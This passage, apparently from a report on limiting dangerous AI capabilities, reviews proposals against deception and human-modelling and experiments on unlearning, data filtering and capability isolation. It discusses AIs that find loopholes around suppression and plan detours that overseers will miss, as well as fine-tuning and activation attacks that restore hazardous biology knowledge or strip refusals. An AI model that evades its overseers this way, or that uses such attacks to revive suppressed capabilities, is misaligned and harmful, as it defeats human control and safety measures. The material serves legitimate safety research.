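where A could be progress in biology and B honesty. As either quantity approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit, so the agent never gives up one entirely for the sake of the other. Another commenter doubted that training would produce such a balance. Rewards for good biology may give the AI a real goal, while penalties for deception give it only a set of reflexes, which it would treat as obstacles once it noticed them.

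A third suggestion was to have the detector also flag attempts to evade it, including any search for something that works like deception but doesn't count as deception. The AI could then find a workaround only by accident. Other commenters replied that a detector this strict would block a lot of ordinary problem-solving, and that getting an AI to use its full abilities to police itself is as hard as giving it any other goal.

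In Bostrom's terms these proposals are motivation selection, not suppression, because they would leave the AI able to deceive.

### Inferring a missing fact

In late 2022 Soares sent Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, comments on draft essays about AI risk. Soares argued in the comments that facts are so closely connected that an AI can work out a missing one from the rest. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarises the exchange that followed.

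His example is an AI whose developers don't want it to know that the Earth is round. While the AI is fairly stupid, they can feed it the writings of flat-Earthers. As it learns more, it may come across the lengths of shadows in two Egyptian cities and repeat a calculation by the ancient Greek scholar Eratosthenes. At noon in midsummer the Sun is directly overhead at Syene but 7.2° from overhead at Alexandria, about 800 kilometres away. Since 7.2° is one fiftieth of a circle, the Earth's circumference is about 50 × 800 = 40,000 kilometres.

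The developers can't prevent this by removing trigonometry, because the AI needs it for other things. They also can't watch for a growing suspicion that the Earth is round, because the AI can gradually learn about trigonometry, shadows and maps, all of it harmless, and then reach the conclusion all at once. If they do block this calculation, the AI may find another way to discover the same fact.

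The example is less decisive than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the Sun is very far away. A flat Earth with a Sun about 6,300 kilometres up would produce the same two shadows. A third measurement, in a city 4,000 kilometres from Syene, would distinguish the two. The Sun there would be 36° from overhead on a round Earth but only about 32° on the flat one.

An AI's chance of recovering a deleted fact depends on how much related evidence its developers leave behind. The shape of the Earth affects navigation, astronomy, time zones and much else, so an AI could infer it even if developers deleted every direct mention. But an AI can't deduce a stranger's password, and it may have to repeat an unpublished experiment to learn the result. Dangerous technical knowledge probably includes both facts that can be inferred and facts that can't, and researchers have begun to test which gaps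 existing models can fill. The intelligence required also varies widely, from school trigonometry for the Earth's shape to superhuman reasoning for Bostrom's peptide example.

Soares also considers an AI that knows the Earth is round but has learned never to use the fact. He complains that people who propose this tend to want the AI for tasks like putting satellites into geosynchronous orbit, which depend on that fact. The same conflict could arise in research. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Discussion* describes an AI that finds its assigned goal impossible, then considers why it wanted the goal and how else it could get the same benefit. Good researchers do this all the time, but an AI that does it will tend to find loopholes wherever its actual goal differs from the intended one. The commenter still gives the argument much less weight than Soares does.

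### AI that doesn't model people

A better target for suppression would be an ability that the AI doesn't need for its work. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI suggest suppressing knowledge of people. They use *human model* to mean anything an AI learns about human preferences, thinking or behaviour. An AI with a good model of people can predict their mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook, so it is already close to being able to manipulate them.

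The ability to understand people is one of the strongest candidates for a capability that different routes to catastrophe share. Persuading an employee, recruiting an accomplice and hiding a plan from an overseer all require some understanding of people. A purely technical attack might not, so suppressing this ability wouldn't block every route, but it would make several harder at once.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably when the AI doesn't know what they approve of. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People inspect the design and like it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, their approval is good evidence that the design is sound. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have produced something that merely looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam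 papers instead of the subject, which makes the exam score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns to make bad designs more appealing, and inspectors then approve 60% of the bad ones, they approve 18 good designs and 48 bad ones. Only 27% of the approved designs are then good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

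The two researchers also worry about bugs. Getting a plus or minus sign wrong in an AI's goal is likely to be much worse when the goal concerns human preferences than when it concerns solving puzzles.

They acknowledge that a transit system is for people, so even describing the task gives the AI information about them. An AI that only proves theorems or designs materials might be safe, but they say it isn't obvious how it would lead to a better future. They note that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers of today's language models rely on enormous amounts of human writing, so following this advice would mean abandoning the main way of building general AI systems.

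### The debate between Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant discussed the proposal in 2021 with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who was later first author of the company's paper on misuse and misalignment. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of their conversation.

By then Garrabrant had a clearer idea of why modelling people is close to manipulating them. He worried less about an AI suddenly switching from one to the other than about overseers being unable to tell which it was doing. With twenty years of hard work, he thought, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones. On this view, it makes sense to suppress more than the harmful ability because the broader restriction is easier to check.

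Shah's main objection was that the proposal rules out a valuable form of oversight. People can train a physics AI by grading only its answers, which reveals little about people. If they also grade its reasoning, the AI will learn a lot about people from their judgements. If they grade only the answers, it may reach good ones by methods that nobody understands. Shah had at first underestimated how much grading the reasoning reveals, and he moved towards Garrabrant on that point. They agreed that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. Garrabrant wanted more work on the neglected one, while Shah thought oversight much more likely to succeed.

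They also disagreed, though less, about how useful an AI that doesn't model people would be. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, shows that such an AI can do valuable science. Shah would have bet against getting general scientific reasoning the same way, because it is so much easier for an AI to learn reasoning from humans. A commenter on the transcript asked why companies would accept this handicap when they could use whatever is fastest and cheapest. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant knew about these incentives but hadn't discussed them because they probably agreed on how strong they were. That is a fair account of the conversation, but it doesn't help the proposal, because companies could still use a competitor's AI that does model people, just as they could use an unstunted AI in Bostrom's discussion.

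Shah thought the approach could lower the risk from an AI somewhat smarter than people, but he was far more worried about using it for a vastly smarter one. An AI with goals of its own might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on the approach forever, so his proposal is a way to gain time.

Audience members and commenters raised two further possibilities. The first was that an AI that understands agents in general might attack whoever is running it without learning that they are human. Shah agreed that anyone taking this approach should probably exclude reasoning about agents too, which would make it even harder to build something useful. The second was to limit the AI's social understanding to that of a five-year-old while leaving its abilities at physical tasks unlimited. This might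 let it follow simple instructions, but its developers would still have to stop it from learning more. Shah made the modest recommendation to steer AI towards work like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### What a detour costs

An AI that finds a workaround hasn't necessarily made the suppression worthless. The workaround may be slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

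An AI that chooses by consequences will take a harmful detour only if it rates the detour above behaving acceptably. Suppose it values the acceptable option at 5 points and the harmful result at 10. If it loses 2 points by taking the detour, it ends up with 8, so it takes it. If it would lose 6, it would end up with only 4, so it behaves acceptably. A developer can therefore succeed without blocking every workaround, provided the AI would lose enough by using any that remain. This may be why Yudkowsky's AI returned to taking out the garbage for a while. As an AI improves, however, it tends to lose less by taking detours.

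A longer detour also gives people more chances to catch the AI. If each step has a 10% chance of attracting attention, independently of the others, a one-step plan has a 10% chance of discovery and a ten-step plan has about a 65% chance. But an AI that plans around its overseers will choose the steps they are least likely to notice. In Soares's story, the purpose of the detour is to attract less attention. Suppressing the AI's ability to model humans could make monitoring more effective, since an AI that knows little about people would find it harder to tell which steps they will miss.

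The benefit then depends on what developers do when they catch a workaround. Suppose there are ten possible workarounds, all equally likely to come first, and overseers can recognise eight of them. They have an 80% chance of recognising the first one the AI tries. If they stop using the system then, the suppression has given them a useful warning. If they train the AI against each workaround they recognise and carry on, they may eventually remove all eight, leaving an AI that passes every test but still has the two workarounds they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant warn of the same effect when developers keep rejecting and repairing flawed systems, because the process selects for whatever fools the people checking.

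## Experiments on unlearning after training

Unlearning has the same weakness as training an AI against each workaround that its overseers recognise. It may remove only the signs of knowledge that people test for, rather than the knowledge itself. Researchers can check by trying to restore the knowledge with further training, then recording how much returns and how much training that takes. If training on a few pages of harmless text restores most of the old score, the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights, because so little text couldn't have taught it.

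### How RMU works

Many of these studies test Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test in 2024. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at one fairly early layer whenever the text concerns a hazardous subject, so the later layers receive little usable information.

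The training uses two collections of text. For biology, the *forget set* consists of research papers close to the WMDP questions. The *retain set* is ordinary Wikipedia text. Training then makes this total as small as possible:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens in the retain set

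Here h is the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ is the activations of an unmodified copy given the same text. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. The notation ‖·‖² denotes squared distance.

Suppose a token had two activations instead of thousands, with h at (1, 2) and the target c·u at (6, 8). The forget loss would be 5² + 6² = 61, and it would reach zero only when h equalled (6, 8). Every hazardous token has the same target, so the model ends up representing sentences about different viruses in much the same way. The retain loss penalises any change in how the model represents Wikipedia.

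In the original experiments on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The best of three older methods cut the biology score to 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on a larger model, Yi-34B, with one question per subject. The search jailbroke the unmodified model in under 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

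On the project's website, Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether." In their paper, they were more cautious, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes the weights of only three layers. They were considering hosted models, where a company can apply unlearning just before release.

The paper contains two other warning signs. Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, although the aim was to keep that knowledge. RMU worked better with a retain set far from the hazardous subject, because closely related text tended to reteach the model the unwanted knowledge.

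### How much came back

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B and two versions they made themselves. One used NPO, a general unlearning method that trains a model away from specified answers. The other used DPO, a standard way of training a model to refuse. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from a retain set of harmless related material, such as general biology. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

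| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after ten examples | Share of the lost score regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten harmless examples can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions about hazardous biology. RMU was less robust than plain refusal training, and NPO was somewhat more robust. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three versions recovered fully.

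Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, by altering its activations while it ran, without changing its weights. These are multiple-choice scores, though, and some of their other attacks produced a model that picked the right options but couldn't hold a conversation.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether useful answers also return. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 grade the model's written answers out of 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning and between 1 and 1.67 afterward, across three unlearning methods. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on general text from public articles on related topics, after checking that the text didn't directly answer any of the questions. The averages rose to between 5.08 and 5.2.

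In another experiment, researchers made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mention Hermione Granger, after which it could name her again. Recovery worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning but less often after heavier unlearning.

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to rule out the possibility that related text teaches the model something new. They chose facts that are practically impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. By their strict standard, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 only if its weights are no different from what they would have been had the answer been 1949.

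For each subject, the researchers made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 facts, fine-tuned it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed those 157 facts from the model, fine-tuning on the others shouldn't help it recall them. For every method tested, accuracy on facts the model had learned in pretraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same fine-tuning.

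The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which is about 79% of the way from guessing (25%) to the original score. Most of the knowledge came back by either measure. Deeb and Roger also found that facts taught in an extra round of fine-tuning are harder to recover than facts from pretraining, so testing an unlearning method on artificial facts added by fine-tuning may make it look better than it is.

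Unlearning did better when testers changed only the prompt. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried reworded questions on eight methods and three families of models. Only ELM clearly failed. One kind of rewording raised the biology score after ELM unlearning from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Models treated with RMU and two other methods resisted the rewording and kept most of their general ability. Models treated with the remaining four also resisted it, but their general scores had fallen, so part of their resistance may just be that they were worse models.

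This is consistent with the results on fine-tuning, because any user can reword a question, whereas Łucki and colleagues assumed full access to the model. RMU therefore seems to give real protection against casual users of a hosted model but very little against anyone who has the weights. Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune models, which Hu and colleagues count as a second way to attack a model.

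The methods also have different weaknesses. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that changing the activations restored 64% of the score lost under NPO, but it confirmed no recovery under GradDiff, which trains a model to do badly on the forget set while maintaining its performance elsewhere. GradDiff is essentially one of the methods that failed Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning test, so passing one kind of test is little evidence that a method will pass the others.

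### Hidden, not erased

Most of these researchers conclude that unlearning hides knowledge but leaves it in the weights. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an online post, draws the same conclusion in its title. Confirming this requires a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, because some subjects may be quick to learn even from scratch.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training images with a classifier trained from scratch without those images. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of the forgotten images right. Fine-tuning them only on other images raised this to nearly 100%, while the classifier trained from scratch stayed at 50%.

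In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when unlearning appears to work perfectly. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

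Two models can give the same answers but differ greatly in how easily a capability returns. This is a serious problem for any safety case that relies on a low WMDP score after unlearning.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that the hiding is so easy to reverse because unlearning adds a single inhibitor that suppresses everything in the forget set. Fine-tuning on part of the set would then disable the inhibitor and restore the rest.

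Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more geometric explanation. They split a model's activations on the forget set into separate directions and ranked these by how much the activations vary along each. A few *dominant components* account for most of the variation, and texts on many different topics share them. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along these components. Fine-tuning then reverses the change there, often by more than 90%, while it reverses much less along the *minor components*. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse is approximately

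1 − exp(−k σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along the component and k is a constant. If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, relearning that has reversed 90% of the change along the first has reversed only about 2% along the second.

### Attempts at repair

Lee and colleagues' third network suggests a fix, since it copied the desired behaviour without inheriting the hidden capability. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called *distillation*. A developer could apply ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a fresh network. That means training a whole model again, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

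damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 makes it start from scratch. Between these extremes, more damage makes the network more resistant to relearning but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing.

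Those results come from small models trained to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division. On WMDP, with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, UNDO also slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to too little repair, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training had used. They may be right, but distilling on much more text would be expensive for a leading system. The extra cost would be much smaller for a company that already plans to distil its model into a cheaper one, because it would only have to apply unlearning first.

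In work revised in January 2026, Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict a model's resistance to relearning from how far its weights had moved during unlearning, and from whether a blend of the original and unlearned weights still works well. They used this to design methods that resist relearning better than earlier ones. Their experiments involve making a classifier forget particular images, so they don't establish how much of its other abilities a language model would lose by forgetting a whole subject. Moving the weights a long way presumably puts everything else the model has learned at more risk.

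Qian and colleagues try to replace the single off-switch with several. In *layered unlearning*, they divide the forget set into parts A, B and C. They first unlearn A while keeping B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. Relearning B should disable the later switches but not the first, which covers only A.

In a toy classification problem with two parts, A and B, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning gave no protection in the other direction, because relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%. RMU on Zephyr-7B showed a similar one-way barrier, so the value of layered unlearning depends on which part an attacker has. Layered unlearning also needs a round of unlearning for each part, and Qian and colleagues accepted models that had lost up to 10% of their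 accuracy on retained tasks. The barrier was weaker when they fine-tuned on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions, and an attacker is more likely to have raw text.

Xiao and colleagues reported the most promising results in May 2026. Their method, MCU, removes the dominant components when calculating the forget loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's design, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. The table shows their results for the WMDP biology questions. "MLP Breaking" is an alternative to RMU, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of each training update.

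| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The method in the last row scores close to guessing even after relearning, and it loses less than one point on MMLU. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU alone barely helped, while CIR by itself cut MLP Breaking's score after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7%. MCU helped more in cybersecurity, where it lowered the combined method's score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. RMU lost about 20 points on MMLU here, compared with one in 2024, so its side effects evidently depend a lot on the model and the settings.

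Xiao and colleagues concentrated on relearning. They left for later work both jailbreaks and the question of whether compressing a model revives what it had unlearned. Łucki and colleagues broke RMU with attacks adapted to it, after standard attacks had failed. A method that is a few months old hasn't been tested much against attacks adapted to it.

### Does a capability have one location?

All these methods try to remove one capability without disturbing the others. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue in *SCALPEL* that capabilities usually don't occupy separate places in a model: one part may contribute to several skills, and a skill may be spread across many parts in different layers. If so, deleting whole parts will either damage other skills or leave much of the target skill intact. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes methods like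 RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately when different kinds of knowledge overlap in them. This may be why RMU damaged knowledge of introductory virology along with the expert material.

Fu and colleagues instead make small changes to weights throughout the model until it can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones in one skill, such as translation or moral reasoning. They report that a Llama model with one billion parameters lost the targeted skill and kept its other general abilities. This is encouraging evidence that the method limits collateral damage, but the training only makes right and wrong answers equally likely. Lee and colleagues showed that a model's outputs can change completely while the capability remains easy to recover.

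Cruder removal can do a lot of damage. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (November 2026), Kum, Kim and colleagues searched three models for weights that matter a lot for computer code but not for general text. They set these weights to zero and, as a control, removed the same number of weights of similar size from elsewhere in each model. The table shows the results of removing about 0.5% of the weights.

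| Model | Coding before | Coding after | Maths before | Maths after | Maths after the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 0 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.4 | 0 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 | 0 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |

Coding ability disappeared in all three models, and the larger Llama model lost most of its mathematics too. The control did little harm to mathematics in that model, so its coding and mathematics seem to share many weights. In Mistral, most of the loss in mathematics also appeared in the control, so it was probably a general effect of deleting weights. Commonsense reasoning suffered much less in every case. A broad skill like planning probably overlaps with useful work at least as much as coding overlaps with mathematics, so deleting it would do considerable harm to that work.

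Kum and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such a region stays in the same place when developers modify a model. They compressed the models in several ways and compared two methods of fine-tuning. A new search afterwards often found substantially different weights, but zeroing the original region still eliminated or nearly eliminated coding in almost every case. A developer could therefore find a region once and expect it to remain a good target. This doesn't mean the skill would remain absent after removal, because the fine-tuning used 500 general-purpose examples and wasn't an attempt to restore coding.

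A model may also have more than one internal way of producing the same behavior. In September 2026, Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *From Latents to Wires*, tried to stop a model from identifying itself as Qwen. They found the components that produced the answer "Qwen" and switched them off. The model then used other components to answer "Alibaba", the name of the company that makes it. It stopped giving either answer only after they switched off both groups of components.

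This is the blocking-set problem again, inside a single model. Jin and colleagues use a method that resembles the greedy search from the study of attack graphs. They close components until no test question brings the target back, then reopen any they didn't need to close. They succeeded in all nine attempts to remove claims of this kind. But the search can only close routes that some test question reveals, and a model's name is a much smaller target than expert virology, which a model can express in countless ways. Jin and colleagues also used the method to remove a model's refusal to produce adult content, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model could use it to remove safeguards.

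Even if a developer deletes every trace of a fact, the model may be able to work it out again, as in Soares's example of the round Earth. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this with family relationships. A model that has forgotten who Carla's grandmother is can deduce the answer if it still knows who Carla's mother is and who that woman's mother is. Making one such fact impossible to deduce could require the model to forget more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods tested on 55 target facts could remove at least 80% of the facts that had to be forgotten while keeping the model at least 80% accurate on the rest. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on unrelated biographical details.

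## Experiments on never teaching the capability

Every unlearning method starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous subject. *Data filtering* instead removes material on the subject from the training text before the model trains on it.

It should be harder to teach a model a capability it never learned than to recover one that was hidden. Training on ten harmless examples recovered most of what RMU had hidden, but training on unrelated text shouldn't teach a filtered model what it never learned. The attacker has to find text that contains the missing facts and train the model on enough of it to learn them.

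The advantage may be smaller in practice. A filtered model is still trained on general biology, which makes virology quicker to learn, and it may have learned some virology from documents the filter missed.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They wanted to remove the biology behind the WMDP questions from about 410 million web documents. Their filter works in stages:

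1. A language model goes through 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and lists scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After pruning, 6,178 terms remain.
2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stay in.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, examines the rest. It discards any document to which it gives more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

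The filtering process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, the last 50 billion of which contained extra scientific material. Apart from the filtering, the models had the same design and training settings, so the researchers could attribute differences in their scores to the filter.

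They concentrated on two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document that contains two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter does the same at first but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%. The table gives scores in percent, and guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

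| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The multiple-choice test is the stricter version of WMDP described earlier. In the second test, the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them and eliminate the weak ones. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored close to chance on this second test, but on the multiple-choice test they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General knowledge of biology or remaining clues in the options may explain the advantage they kept.

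Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the question format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on hazardous biology, and the gap between them stayed the same.

These models are weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, far below the scores of the openly released models mentioned earlier. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a weak model.

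### Ten thousand steps of retraining

For comparison, the researchers applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model. This method resembles RMU, but it pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction, while RMU pushes them towards a fixed target. They also tried a version with extra training against attacks on the activations. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking scored lower on the multiple-choice test, and filtering scored lower when the researchers scored each answer separately.

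When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the scores of the models trained on filtered data didn't change on hazardous biology. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, while the filtered models had never learned it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 hazardous papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier methods applied after training.

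This isn't much protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They put more hope in the shortage of good training text, because WMDP was expensive to build. This is only partly convincing, because the papers in WMDP came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. An attacker would mainly have to pay for the expertise to choose the right ones. Text that explains how to make an actual weapon is presumably much harder to find. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI accordingly claims tamper resistance, not robustness, and hopes this will be enough against attackers who have little data.

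One attack worked better than the researchers expected. Altering activations while the models ran considerably raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but the attack failed when the researchers scored each answer separately. They suspect it helped the models exploit the multiple-choice format without teaching them any biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack, and the combination performed best against the attacks overall.

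The researchers also tested whether teaching the filtered models falsehoods worked better than leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one set and absurd in another, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

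### Slow relearning is not proof of ignorance

The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning may not come entirely from their lack of knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) reports an experiment on the same models. The experiment rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing any of its outputs. After the rescaling, fine-tuning made slower progress on the unfiltered model than on the filtered one.

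Two models that behave identically can respond differently to the same training step. Suppose one model multiplies two of its weights, 2 and 3, to get 6, and another gets the same result from weights of 0.2 and 30. If a training step adds 0.1 to each weight, the first product becomes 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51 and the second becomes 0.3 × 30.1 = 9.03.

Filtered models' near-guessing scores, and the failure of Wikipedia text to revive any of the missing biology, are separate evidence that the models don't know it. But a developer can't infer ignorance from slow relearning alone, and an attacker could presumably reverse a known rescaling. The October result also applies only to particular runs with a particular training budget.

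Developers can also try to make relearning slower on purpose. *DETER* (November 2026) combines filtering with active suppression of the target subject during pretraining. The resulting models were substantially harder to fine-tune on that subject than models given only filtering or unlearned after training, and they lost little general ability. It would be useful to know whether the added resistance survives attacks designed to defeat it, since the rescaling experiment shows that some kinds of resistance have little to do with what a model knows.

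### What the filter gets wrong

Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. On a test set that mixed scientific papers with web pages, the list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The list includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". An ordinary article about vaccines could easily contain two such terms, and the strong filter would discard it. Discarding such documents had surprisingly little effect on the general tests, perhaps partly because the team replaced some of them with harmless scientific ones. But MMLU tests biology only up to about college level. A vaccine researcher may need the expert material that the filter is meant to remove, and giving that researcher a better model would require another training run.

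Missed documents may matter more as models grow, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. If the training text contained a million hazardous documents, a filter that caught 98% of them would miss about 20,000, close to the number of papers in the fine-tuning attack. But such leftover documents evidently didn't teach the 6.9-billion-parameter models very much.

Removing smaller pieces of text can reduce both mistakes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, for the same loss of useful ability, a model learns less of the unwanted subject when individual tokens are removed than when whole documents are. The method required little compute, tolerated imperfect labels and worked better on larger models.

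### SGTM, a reserved part of the network

Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous material but control where it goes. *Capability isolation* means training a model so that one capability sits in parameters that the developer can switch off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject and treats each piece of training text according to its label:

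- When the text is hazardous, the whole model processes it, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- When the text is clearly harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- When the label is uncertain, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

SGTM has an advantage over filtering on the uncertain text. Suppose the target is Spanish. Once the reserved weights have become good at Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes those weights too, because the model is already using them to predict Spanish. Deleting them then removes much of the Spanish that the model learned from unlabelled text.

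Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a filter would have let all of it through. The leak also shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

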